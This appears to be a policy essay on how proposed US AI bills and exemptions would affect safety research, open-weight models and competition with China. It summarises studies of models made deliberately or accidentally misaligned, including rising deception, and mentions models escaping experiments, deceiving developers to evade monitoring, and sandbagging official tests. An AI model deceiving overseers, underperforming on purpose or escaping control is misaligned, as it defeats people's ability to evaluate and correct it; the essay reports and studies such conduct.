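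*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave everyone wrongly confident that a model was safe. Chen and colleagues reduced that danger by working only on failures with existing benchmarks, but they acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to grade.

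### Models trained to misbehave

Safety researchers train "model organisms", which are models with a known fault, to check whether a detector finds the fault and whether a remedy removes it. Medical researchers similarly breed mice with a known disease to test treatments.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used three such models, which the researchers had made misaligned with medical, financial and sports material. Each model answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. At these rates, researchers can collect hundreds of misaligned answers in an afternoon, while an ordinary model might produce only a handful.

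Under S. 5493, a model that researchers had trained to lie would seem to have a banned trait, since Roll Call reported that the bill's list includes deceiving humans. The researchers could hardly claim they didn't know the model would deceive, because that was the purpose of the project. Their best defence would be that a small model that lies about medicine could never lead to superintelligence, but this would help only if a court treated the bill's wording about superintelligence as a real limit.

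Researchers can also create a deceptive model without meaning to. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that deception rose in every model. Now that this result is public, a prosecutor could argue that anyone who repeats such an experiment is acting recklessly.

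The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would restrict these projects less. A model organism might meet the bill's definition of scheming, but that wouldn't make the model illegal.

Some caution about model organisms is reasonable. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to lie can do little harm in a laboratory, but a frontier model trained to deceive its operators and given access to tools might escape the experiment. An exemption for safety research could treat the two differently.

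### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

A limit on larger open models would do little harm to safety research if findings from small models hold at the frontier, because researchers could do most of their work with models that no compute threshold would affect. Otherwise, outside researchers would need open models near the frontier, and the limit would prevent them from doing important work.

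Betley's experiment provided early evidence that a model's size affects how often it becomes misaligned. Quanta Magazine reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is smaller than GPT-4o, became misaligned less often, and that GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked for code. A group that had tested only GPT-4o mini would probably have missed the effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein found the same pattern across more models. They trained each of the 12 open models twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 (1 would be perfect), and it rose to 0.90 when they used medical data instead of code. With so few very large models in the sample, the apparent threshold of 200 billion parameters could be due in large part to peculiarities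 of those two.

Repeatedly training models on their own outputs also increased misalignment more in larger models. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that this effect grew steadily with size across six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and that the smallest model became less misaligned. Smaller models complied more with harmful requests before this training, so they had less room to get worse.

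But Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between size and susceptibility in their eight models. They trained each combination only once, so chance could hide a moderate link. The choice of data also matters a lot. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports instead of insecure code, and got malicious answers up to 40% of the time. They produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Once someone has discovered a problem, researchers can often find a way to reproduce it in a small model.

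Remedies developed on small models seem to work on at least somewhat larger ones. Chen and colleagues tried the agents' methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the gains persisted. But none of those models can have had more than about 33 billion parameters, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model released this summer, has 2.8 trillion.

The team also ran a test much closer to the frontier. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of about 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is good evidence that the search procedure works on a strong model. It doesn't show that remedies found on small models would work on a strong one, because Sonnet searched for a new remedy. Only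 people with Anthropic's permission could have run this test.

On this evidence, small models are adequate for studying many known problems but poor for discovering new ones. How much a limit on larger open models would hinder safety research therefore depends on where the limit is. DeepSeek-V3.1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train and Qwen3-235B about 4.8 × 10^24, by the 6ND formula. Both are below the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders bill, so the pause would still allow open models large enough to show emergent misalignment reliably. But outside researchers would lose the next generation of open models, in which an unknown problem might first appear. The MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would rule out even new models of the present size.

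### Whether a pause would buy time

Supporters of a pause argue that AI is becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to control it, and that slowing development would give them time to catch up. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The pause in S. 5493 has a more modest condition. It could end once the new department had its rules in place, even if researchers had not solved any safety problems by then.

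Past safety research gives the argument some support. In the classification mentioned earlier, a language model also rated how much 477 papers and posts depended on the most capable models of their time. It judged that only 2.7% could not have reached their main result without one. It also found that 64% of all the work, and 87% of the interpretability work, used weaker models or none. Interpretability researchers could work for years with the models they already have.

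Chen and colleagues give another reason to expect safety work to fall behind. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and testing a remedy for those would take far longer. Feedback is easier to get in capabilities research, so progress there might not slow down as much.

The usual reply is that some dangers can't be studied before the models that have them exist. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are new at the frontier or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. The classification is weak evidence against this reply because it covers only published work, which leaves out anything companies found but didn't publish and any problems nobody has discovered. Even in the published work, stronger models improved another 33% of the papers without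 being essential, and the share that needed a frontier model rose to 7.3% among the most cited.

More capable models are also better research assistants. Chen's agents relied on a model that had not existed a year earlier, and a pause in 2025 would have delayed their results. Supporters of a pause can answer that these assistants also speed up capabilities research, probably more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

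Both sides could be right, depending on how long a pause lasts. Outside researchers often study models that are a year or more behind the frontier, so a one-year pause would hardly change what they work on. During a ten-year pause, they would eventually learn all they could about newer dangers from the old models, though they are nowhere near that point now.

For safety researchers, the length of the pause probably matters less than which models they may keep using during it. A law that stopped new training runs but left existing models alone would give them more time to study those models, at little loss to their work. S. 5493 would also forbid possession of systems with a listed trait, so it could take away the models they need to study.

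In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) find little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models. Outsiders can do that research only if such models are available.

### Weights without the training data

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), thinks the debate over open weights overlooks what science needs. In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (August 4, 2026), he says that someone who downloads a model can run it but can't see what it learned from or why it behaves as it does. He calls this kind of release "open distribution". He considers a model truly open only if it meets the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tools and either the training data or a description of it thorough enough to audit.

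Landay says that researchers who have only a model's weights can't do several kinds of research, such as studying how training data shapes the model's cultural assumptions or auditing how fairly it represents different groups. Work on emergent misalignment has run into the same limit. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) found features that controlled misalignment in four open-weight models. When they strengthened a single feature in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

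That is a plausible origin for the misaligned personas, but a match doesn't prove it. To test it, someone would have to remove the stories from the training data and retrain the model, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text about biological threats. Researchers can do this only if they have the original data and code or train a comparable model themselves. Of the five model families that Chen's agents worked on, only the Allen Institute's Olmo has public training data and code.

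Landay wants universities to build leading-edge systems instead of studying other people's. Stanford would benefit from that policy, but the scientific argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Landay's proposal conflicts with the bills more than a defence of open weights would. A university can study emergent misalignment in a downloaded model without training anything large, but a fully open model near the frontier would probably exceed 10^25 operations and fall under the Sanders pause.

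People who want to slow AI development would have more reason to object to a fully open model than to published weights alone, because others could learn from its training data and code how to build the next model. The MIRI draft would restrict the publication of better training methods for that reason, even when a safety researcher needed them to check how a model came to misbehave.

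## Moving open development abroad

If the Sanders pause stopped American universities from building the fully open models that Landay wants, labs in other countries would keep publishing weights, and American researchers could download those instead. A limit on American open models reduces the use of such models only as far as people fail to find foreign replacements:

net reduction = domestic reduction × (1 − share replaced abroad)

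Suppose, using invented numbers, that a limit leads 1,000 American research groups to give up new domestic models, and 700 of them switch to comparable foreign ones. The number of groups using such models would fall by 300. If the foreign models were one and a half times as risky, those 700 groups would create as much risk as 1,050 did before, so the limit would slightly increase the total risk.

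The share depends heavily on what one counts. A user can switch to another open model in an afternoon, so the share may be close to 1 for everyday use. But if OpenAI cancels a training run of 10^27 operations, no foreign lab can quickly run it instead. Critics of the bills mostly talk about users and markets, while people who fear superintelligence care about the most capable system anywhere in the world, so both could be right about the share they have in mind.

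### Chinese models in American companies and laboratories

On November 20, two Republican House chairmen published the results of a seven-month inquiry, the most detailed recent evidence on companies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

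Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would not include this use. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a Moonshot model, but the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

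The committees did not pick these companies at random, so the report is better evidence of how firms use Chinese models than of how many do. It also suggests that switching is usually easy. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Companies that can stop using Chinese models that quickly could presumably do the same with American ones.

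The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes China as having gone "all in" on open models. According to a summary of the paper on longform.social, developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, and seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November and December 2025 came from Chinese labs. Download counts are a crude measure of use, because an automated server may fetch the same file every night, while a company may download it once and serve millions of customers.

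They also don't separate universities from businesses. The safety research described earlier is a more direct, though narrow, sign of academic dependence on Chinese models. Much of the work on emergent misalignment used Qwen models, and the only two open models that reliably showed the effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's study were Chinese.

### American alternatives

Companies give practical reasons for choosing Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, wants models it can customise and run cheaply. It also reports that Replit found Moonshot's Kimi K3 "pretty exceptional" at design in early tests. The House chairmen concluded that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance buyers wanted.

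Eleven days later, Amazon released a new candidate, Ergo, a model with downloadable weights that the company presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests. Ergo may be good enough for a company that mainly wants cheap code.

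It is less useful for a researcher who needs to know what data a model was trained on. The Allen Institute's Olmo models remain the main American option for that purpose, but they are much smaller than the leading Chinese models. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron models fill some of that gap in size.

Investors want more such models. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that whoever supplies the models on which others build will supply the infrastructure of the world's AI. The firm invests in companies that would profit from cheap open models. The Sanders pause would work against this aim, since Amazon could not train a successor to Ergo with 10^25 operations or more, while Moonshot could continue.

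### How much China could replace

ITIF makes a broad version of this objection to the superintelligence ban. It argues that China will not stop because the United States does, so the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". In effect, this assumes that the share replaced abroad is 1, meaning that all the development stopped in the United States would happen elsewhere.

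In June 2026, before the Sanders bill existed, Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu made a narrower argument in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. They were worried about rules aimed specifically at open models. They write that many American start-ups can't afford Anthropic's or OpenAI's prices, and that much of the world wants cheap, adaptable models just as much. They argue that if the United States limits its own open models, other countries will adopt China's. They see the popularity of Chinese models as a reason to support open development at home.

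Their prediction about users is probably right, given how many have switched without any ban. ITIF's claim of "nothing" is harder to defend, because American labs are still ahead. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the House China committee for the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If American labs stopped and Chinese labs kept their pace, the world's best model would be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. If Chinese labs slowed to half their pace, it would be 25 months behind after three years.

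The lead may be shorter in cyber offense, where it matters most. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The committee adds that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

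Supporters of a pause have two reasons to expect Chinese labs to slow down. The first is that the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The sponsors' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* (Office of Senator Sanders, September 3) names export controls as a way to prevent superintelligence in other countries. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations and about eight years to perform 10^27. Controls that left a Chinese lab with 10,000 comparable chips would therefore keep it from the largest training runs but hardly affect its ability to publish the kind of model universities use.

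The controls also fail to keep all restricted chips out of China. Pearson (2026), in *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*, reports the China committee's finding that "sophisticated smuggling networks" supply them. Washington approved exports of Nvidia's second most advanced chip in December 2025, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper. The newspaper quotes the U.S.-China commission's view that open development lets China "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints".

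The second reason is distillation. The House chairmen say much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities that Chinese developers took from American models by querying them through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 such accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the average exchange were 2,000 tokens, that would be 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. A small amount of well-chosen material can still teach a model a lot about coding or using tools, so distillation probably helps Chinese labs catch up faster but doesn't replace their own training.

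If American companies stopped building stronger models, Chinese labs would have nothing new to copy, although they could keep querying the existing ones. Under a law that restricted only open models, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep improving their closed models, Chinese labs would keep learning from them, and American universities would download the results from China. Lambert and Xu's objection is therefore stronger against limits on open weights alone than against a pause that applies to everyone.

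### If the United States acts alone

The effect on an American university depends on whether the law only stops training or also forbids possession.

| Case | Who still publishes new models above the limit | University under a pause alone | University under a possession ban too |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | China, Europe and others | Switches to foreign weights | Must delete models with a listed trait, while colleagues abroad keep theirs |
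| US and allies | Mainly China | Relies more on Chinese weights | Must delete them, as must colleagues in allied countries if they adopt the ban |
| US and China agree | Perhaps a few other countries | Keeps old weights and gets few new ones | Must delete files that still exist on drives around the world |

Under a pause alone, downloading a finished Chinese model would probably be legal, since the university would not be developing anything. Its researchers might even get better open models than any American lab could lawfully train. But they would have less say in how those models were built, and some Chinese models avoid or slant political subjects, which matters more to a social scientist than to someone studying network internals. China could also cut off the supply. The House chairmen note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.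 The university could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but they would gradually fall behind newer ones.

The possession ban in S. 5493 would close off this route for any model with a listed trait. Officials could enforce it fairly well against a university, which has an address, an inventory of servers, lawyers and federal grants to lose. The government could also order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove a model, and most students would not look for it elsewhere.

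Officials could do much less about everyone else. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary 2-terabyte drive. People could download them from a Chinese site or get them from each other. Investigators could search for exact copies by their digital fingerprints, but saving the weights in a different format or fine-tuning them changes the fingerprint. It took an outside developer to discover what was inside Composer 2, a well-known commercial product, and a renamed model on a private server would be much harder to find.

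Running the model is harder to hide than storing it. Just holding those weights in chip memory takes about 18 H100s, two more than the MIRI draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. An inspector who tracks chips might catch a large user, but people can run smaller models, or large ones slowly, on far less equipment.

A possession ban would thus be easiest to enforce against the people most likely to obey it. It would still have some value, because large organisations can do more with a model than a hobbyist can. But a ban would not have protected the South Korean banks that, according to the House report, a hacker breached this autumn using a Chinese attack tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

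Roll Call reports that Casar has acknowledged the objection that the United States should not impose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Supporters of pausing first can cite nuclear testing as a precedent. Congress halted American tests in 1992 while China continued its own. China conducted its last test in July 1996 and signed the test-ban treaty that September. The 1992 law let the United States resume testing after September 1996 if another country tested, and Congress could write a similar condition into an AI pause.

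The comparison has limits. Seismometers can detect an underground explosion from another continent, but nobody has an equally reliable way to detect a training run. The United States also kept its nuclear arsenal when it stopped testing, whereas S. 5493 might bar American companies from keeping their best models. Opponents can reasonably argue that the United States would then be giving up something it could trade for Chinese restraint.

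### If allies join

The sponsors' summary also calls for "allied coordination". Allies matter more for their place in the chip supply chain than for their models. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. Tighter controls by these governments would do more to slow large Chinese training runs than another American rule would.

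If allied countries took part, American universities would lose the easiest substitutes, because France's Mistral and the Swiss universities behind Apertus would have to stop at the same threshold. Fewer foreign models would be available, but a larger share of them would be Chinese. A lawmaker worried about both superintelligence and dependence on Beijing would welcome the smaller supply but be dismayed by the larger Chinese share.

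If allies also banned possession of published weights, a researcher could no longer avoid the law by moving to Zurich or asking a colleague in Toronto to run an experiment. Agreement would be difficult, because allies would have to abandon a principle they have applied for decades. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, generally leaves out software already in the public domain. The Biden administration likewise exempted published weights in January 2025, when it proposed worldwide controls on the weights of the largest closed models. The Trump administration dropped that rule before companies had to comply.

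### If the United States and China agree

An agreement with China would do the most to reduce the share replaced abroad, because the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable models. S. 5493 would direct the new AI department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, has asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

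In September, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. But two weeks later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the administration had set up a high-level task force on superintelligence and acknowledged serious risks that governments must address, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026).

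China's aims may leave room for a deal. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim to build artificial general intelligence and mainly want to put AI to use. If he is right, Beijing might agree fairly readily to give up superintelligence. It would have more reason to resist a low compute threshold, because that would also stop the models its factories and exporters rely on.

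The effect on academic research would depend on the threshold. With a limit of 10^27 operations, Chinese labs could keep publishing models much like today's, and few academics would notice a change. With a limit of 10^25, new open models would improve only as fast as training methods did, unless labs in other countries stepped in.

Even then, the two governments could only stop others from hosting a dangerous model and prosecute companies that used it, while copies survived in countries outside the agreement. An agreement would be much more effective at preventing a dangerous release than at reversing one, which is a reason to negotiate before open models acquire the abilities people fear.

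### Promoting open models while banning the most advanced

Other members of Congress want more American open models. Three days after Sanders and Casar first announced their bill, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House chairmen followed in November with 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

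Congress could pass both kinds of law. The government would pay for open models that stayed below the compute threshold and had no banned trait, and would prohibit the rest. With a threshold of 10^26, the two aims would hardly conflict at present. Universities might benefit, since they could get public money for the models they study most.

The Sanders bill would make this much harder. An American lab limited to fewer than 10^25 training operations would have to compete with Chinese labs that could use more. Better methods would help, but Chinese labs could use them too, particularly if the American lab published its code and data. The funding ban could also conflict with the promotion law, because an agency might pay for a model under that law and learn only after training that the model had a banned trait. Congress would have to specify what happens to the money and the weights in that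 case.

Universities would fare worst if Congress passed both sets of restrictions without the funding. The pause would stop new American models above the threshold, and the China rules would keep researchers on federal contracts from using the foreign replacements. Hawley's decoupling bill could extend the China restrictions to anyone who downloads a Chinese model. An engineer at DoorDash could pay to use a closed model instead, but an interpretability group on a defence contract would be left with whatever American weights already existed.

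## Exemptions and what they would let through

To slow a few companies without cutting researchers off from both American and foreign models, Congress will have to write an exemption. Sanders and Casar's summary of the superintelligence ban mentions no exemption for open or academic work, and neither do press accounts of the introduced text. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also covers open releases, and only its 10^26 threshold exempts smaller open labs.

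Drafters could exempt small training runs, models well behind the frontier, universities, safety research, work inside secure facilities, or approved work on public computers. Each exemption would spare different people, and a company trying to avoid the rules would exploit each one differently.

### A fixed compute floor

A compute floor exempts anyone who trains a model with fewer than a stated number of operations. At the levels in the congressional bills, this includes nearly all academics who train their own models. Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and a company could cheat by splitting a training run or distilling a larger model.

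Open labs can also reach restricted abilities without breaking the rules, because training methods improve while the compute thresholds stay fixed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is above every threshold in the congressional bills. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, which is below all of them. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and Grok 4 scored 147.4, too close to call either one better. Epoch labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative. Even if the true figure was a tenth as large, Moonshot matched Grok 4 on the index in under seven months with about a ninth of the compute.

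### How far open models trail closed ones

The newest measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models is from December 3. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of leading open-weight models on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found the first publicly available closed model to reach each score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

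Raschka gives no margin of error, and his result depends on the day he chose, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4.

Epoch AI's method avoids both problems, though its figures are older. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recalculated the scores. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples. On average, open models were four months behind. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, with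 a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

These estimates probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch suspects that open labs tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, and closed labs don't always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private testers may run open models through outside hosts that degrade their performance, which could explain part of that difference.

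Other measurements cover narrower abilities. Barry and Lee, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch index of hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute made its own comparison, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla supports open models, but its result is close to Epoch's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

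| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Semafor, on the UK institute | August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Barry and Lee | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
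| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days; 177 for American models |

Suppose Congress paused closed models at today's level but exempted every training run below 10^25 operations. If open labs kept up their recent pace, downloadable models would match the paused ones in roughly three to eight months and then overtake them, so the most capable new models would be ones that nobody could withdraw after release.

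That pace might not last, because the floor would limit open labs' compute and the pause would leave them no new closed models to learn from. At the rate assumed earlier, open labs relying only on more efficient methods would need about four years to match a closed model trained with 10^27 operations. The Kimi K2.5 result suggests that four years is an overestimate, but the measured lag is probably too short an estimate.

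### A line that moves with the frontier

Congress could instead exempt models according to how far they trail the most advanced ones. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed wording for this in September 2026, quoted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). Under his wording, developers could continue to build narrow tools and models that they reasonably expect to be "significantly below the current frontier in software development, cyber, and autonomous capabilities". Before building systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to show a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient.

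Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency, endorses this wording but opposes the Sanders-Casar ban. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far and would leave the United States behind. Under Aguirre's standard, a company could earn permission to continue, which gives it an incentive to solve the safety problems. Marcus also calls the ban naive about how hard benchmarking is. The same criticism applies to Aguirre's standard, because officials would need benchmarks to decide which models are at the frontier and which are below it.

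Any developer could qualify, including a university, a non-profit or a start-up. The developer would make the first judgement by predicting a model's abilities before training, and the authority could dispute that judgement. California's SB 1047 originally had a similar "limited duty exemption", which developers could claim before training if they had good reason to believe that a model would be no more capable than ones already known to lack dangerous abilities. *Thoughts on SB 1047* criticised legislators for removing it, arguing that this would substantially raise costs for some developers behind the frontier without improving safety.

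Much would depend on how officials defined "significantly". Suppose they used Raschka's index and required a gap of 40 points. The leader scores 368, so the limit would be 328. Amazon could publish Ergo, at 323, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337, would be over the limit. If the required gap were 25 points, both would be legal.

During a pause, the leader would stay at 368 and the limit at 328. Amazon could improve Ergo by five points and would then have to stop too. Unlike a fixed compute floor, a limit that moves with the frontier caps how good open models can get for as long as the frontier stands still.

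The result would be quite different if Congress measured the gap in months. If open models had to be six months behind closed ones, then six months into the pause, open labs could publish models as capable as any closed model that existed when the pause began.

The limit would rise as frontier models improved. An open model that was too dangerous to publish in March could become legal to publish in September because a closed model had improved. A rising limit is reasonable for hacking if defenders have used the closed model to repair their systems by then. It is harder to justify for biological weapons, because a stronger closed model may do little to protect people from a pathogen.

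The limit might also be harder to meet in one skill than in others. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects open models to stay closest to closed ones in coding, because public code is plentiful and software can check the answers. If a model had to be well behind in all three of Aguirre's areas, a lab's model might not qualify because of its coding ability, even if it trailed by more than half a year in hacking.

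Developers could abuse the standard by training a model to do badly on official tests and restoring its abilities later. A leading company could also keep its best system secret, which would hold down the limit for its open competitors. If Chinese labs overtook the paused American ones, officials would have to decide which country's models define the frontier.

### Exempting universities

New York has already enacted an exemption for universities in its RAISE Act, which requires transparency from developers of frontier models and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), the act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. The section mentions no application or approval, so a university would decide for itself whether its work qualifies, and the state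 could challenge that decision later.

Cornell would qualify for the exemption, but Stanford would not, because it is in another state, nor would the Allen Institute, because it is not a college. The difference hardly matters now, since no university has trained a model near the act's threshold of 10^26 operations. It would matter much more under a federal bill with a lower threshold or a ban on particular traits, because a non-profit could then be prosecuted for research that a university could do legally.

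A company could try to route a project through a university by giving a professor money, chips and engineers, letting the university train the model, and taking an exclusive licence at the end. New York's legislators anticipated part of this scheme. An earlier State Senate text treated a company that received full intellectual property rights to a frontier model as the model's developer, provided the seller kept none of those rights. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* describes the same clause in the version that went to the governor. A university could have kept the clause from applying by retaining the right to use the model in its teaching.

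When New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described the university exemption as limited to research that the university did not later assign to another party. The governor signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and that limit no longer appears in the act's definitions or exceptions.

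New York's act may leave a loophole for companies that buy models from universities. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a company that bought a finished model and used it unchanged might have no obligations under it. If the company fine-tuned the model, the state could argue that it had become a developer, because the act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. The act also combines the revenue of companies under common control, but sponsoring a laboratory doesn't by itself give a company control of the university.

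Congress could close this loophole by refusing the exemption whenever a company gets exclusive rights or early access to the model, but that would also disqualify many ordinary partnerships. The amNewYork opinion article *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law* warned that even the original act could disrupt joint work between universities and companies on diseases such as cancer.

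Some academic institutions opposed the RAISE Act despite the exemption. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that a group of technology companies and academic institutions had spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against it. The institutions may have objected because the exemption does not cover the companies that supply their models or pay for their research.

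### Exempting safety research

An exemption based on purpose would cover people studying how to detect, prevent or repair dangerous behaviour, whoever employs them. It would protect independent researchers and non-profits that a university exemption leaves out.

The RAISE Act has a narrow provision of this kind. Under the definitions in the New York State Senate text, a frontier model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, unless it occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Providing a model to someone mainly for development or evaluation also does not count as deployment. Neither provision clearly covers training a model to be deceptive, but the act applies only to models far larger than those most safety researchers train.

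Researchers would first decide whether their project qualified for an exemption, and a prosecutor might later disagree, so cautious ones would want approval in advance. Universities already have boards that review experiments on human subjects, and similar boards could examine an AI project's purpose, the size of the model and the plans for containing it.

A company could easily abuse a broad version of this exemption. The agents that searched for ways to make small models more honest were doing automated AI research, and a company could use similar agents to make models more capable. Its lawyers could describe much of that work as safety research, and sometimes that description would be accurate.

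An exemption would be easier to enforce if it depended on what researchers do rather than why they do it. Congress could limit the size of the model, forbid connecting it to the internet, and require researchers to keep the weights private if they deliberately made the model harmful. An inspector can check all three conditions. Keeping the weights private would make replication harder, although researchers could still publish their method or share the weights with other approved groups.

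### Secure facilities and public computers

Licensed access would let approved researchers study powerful models without requiring developers to publish the weights. The Census Bureau has a comparable system for confidential data. Researchers submit a proposal, pass a background check and work in a secure environment, and officials review the results before releasing them. An AI facility run this way could let outsiders read the internal activations of a closed frontier model.

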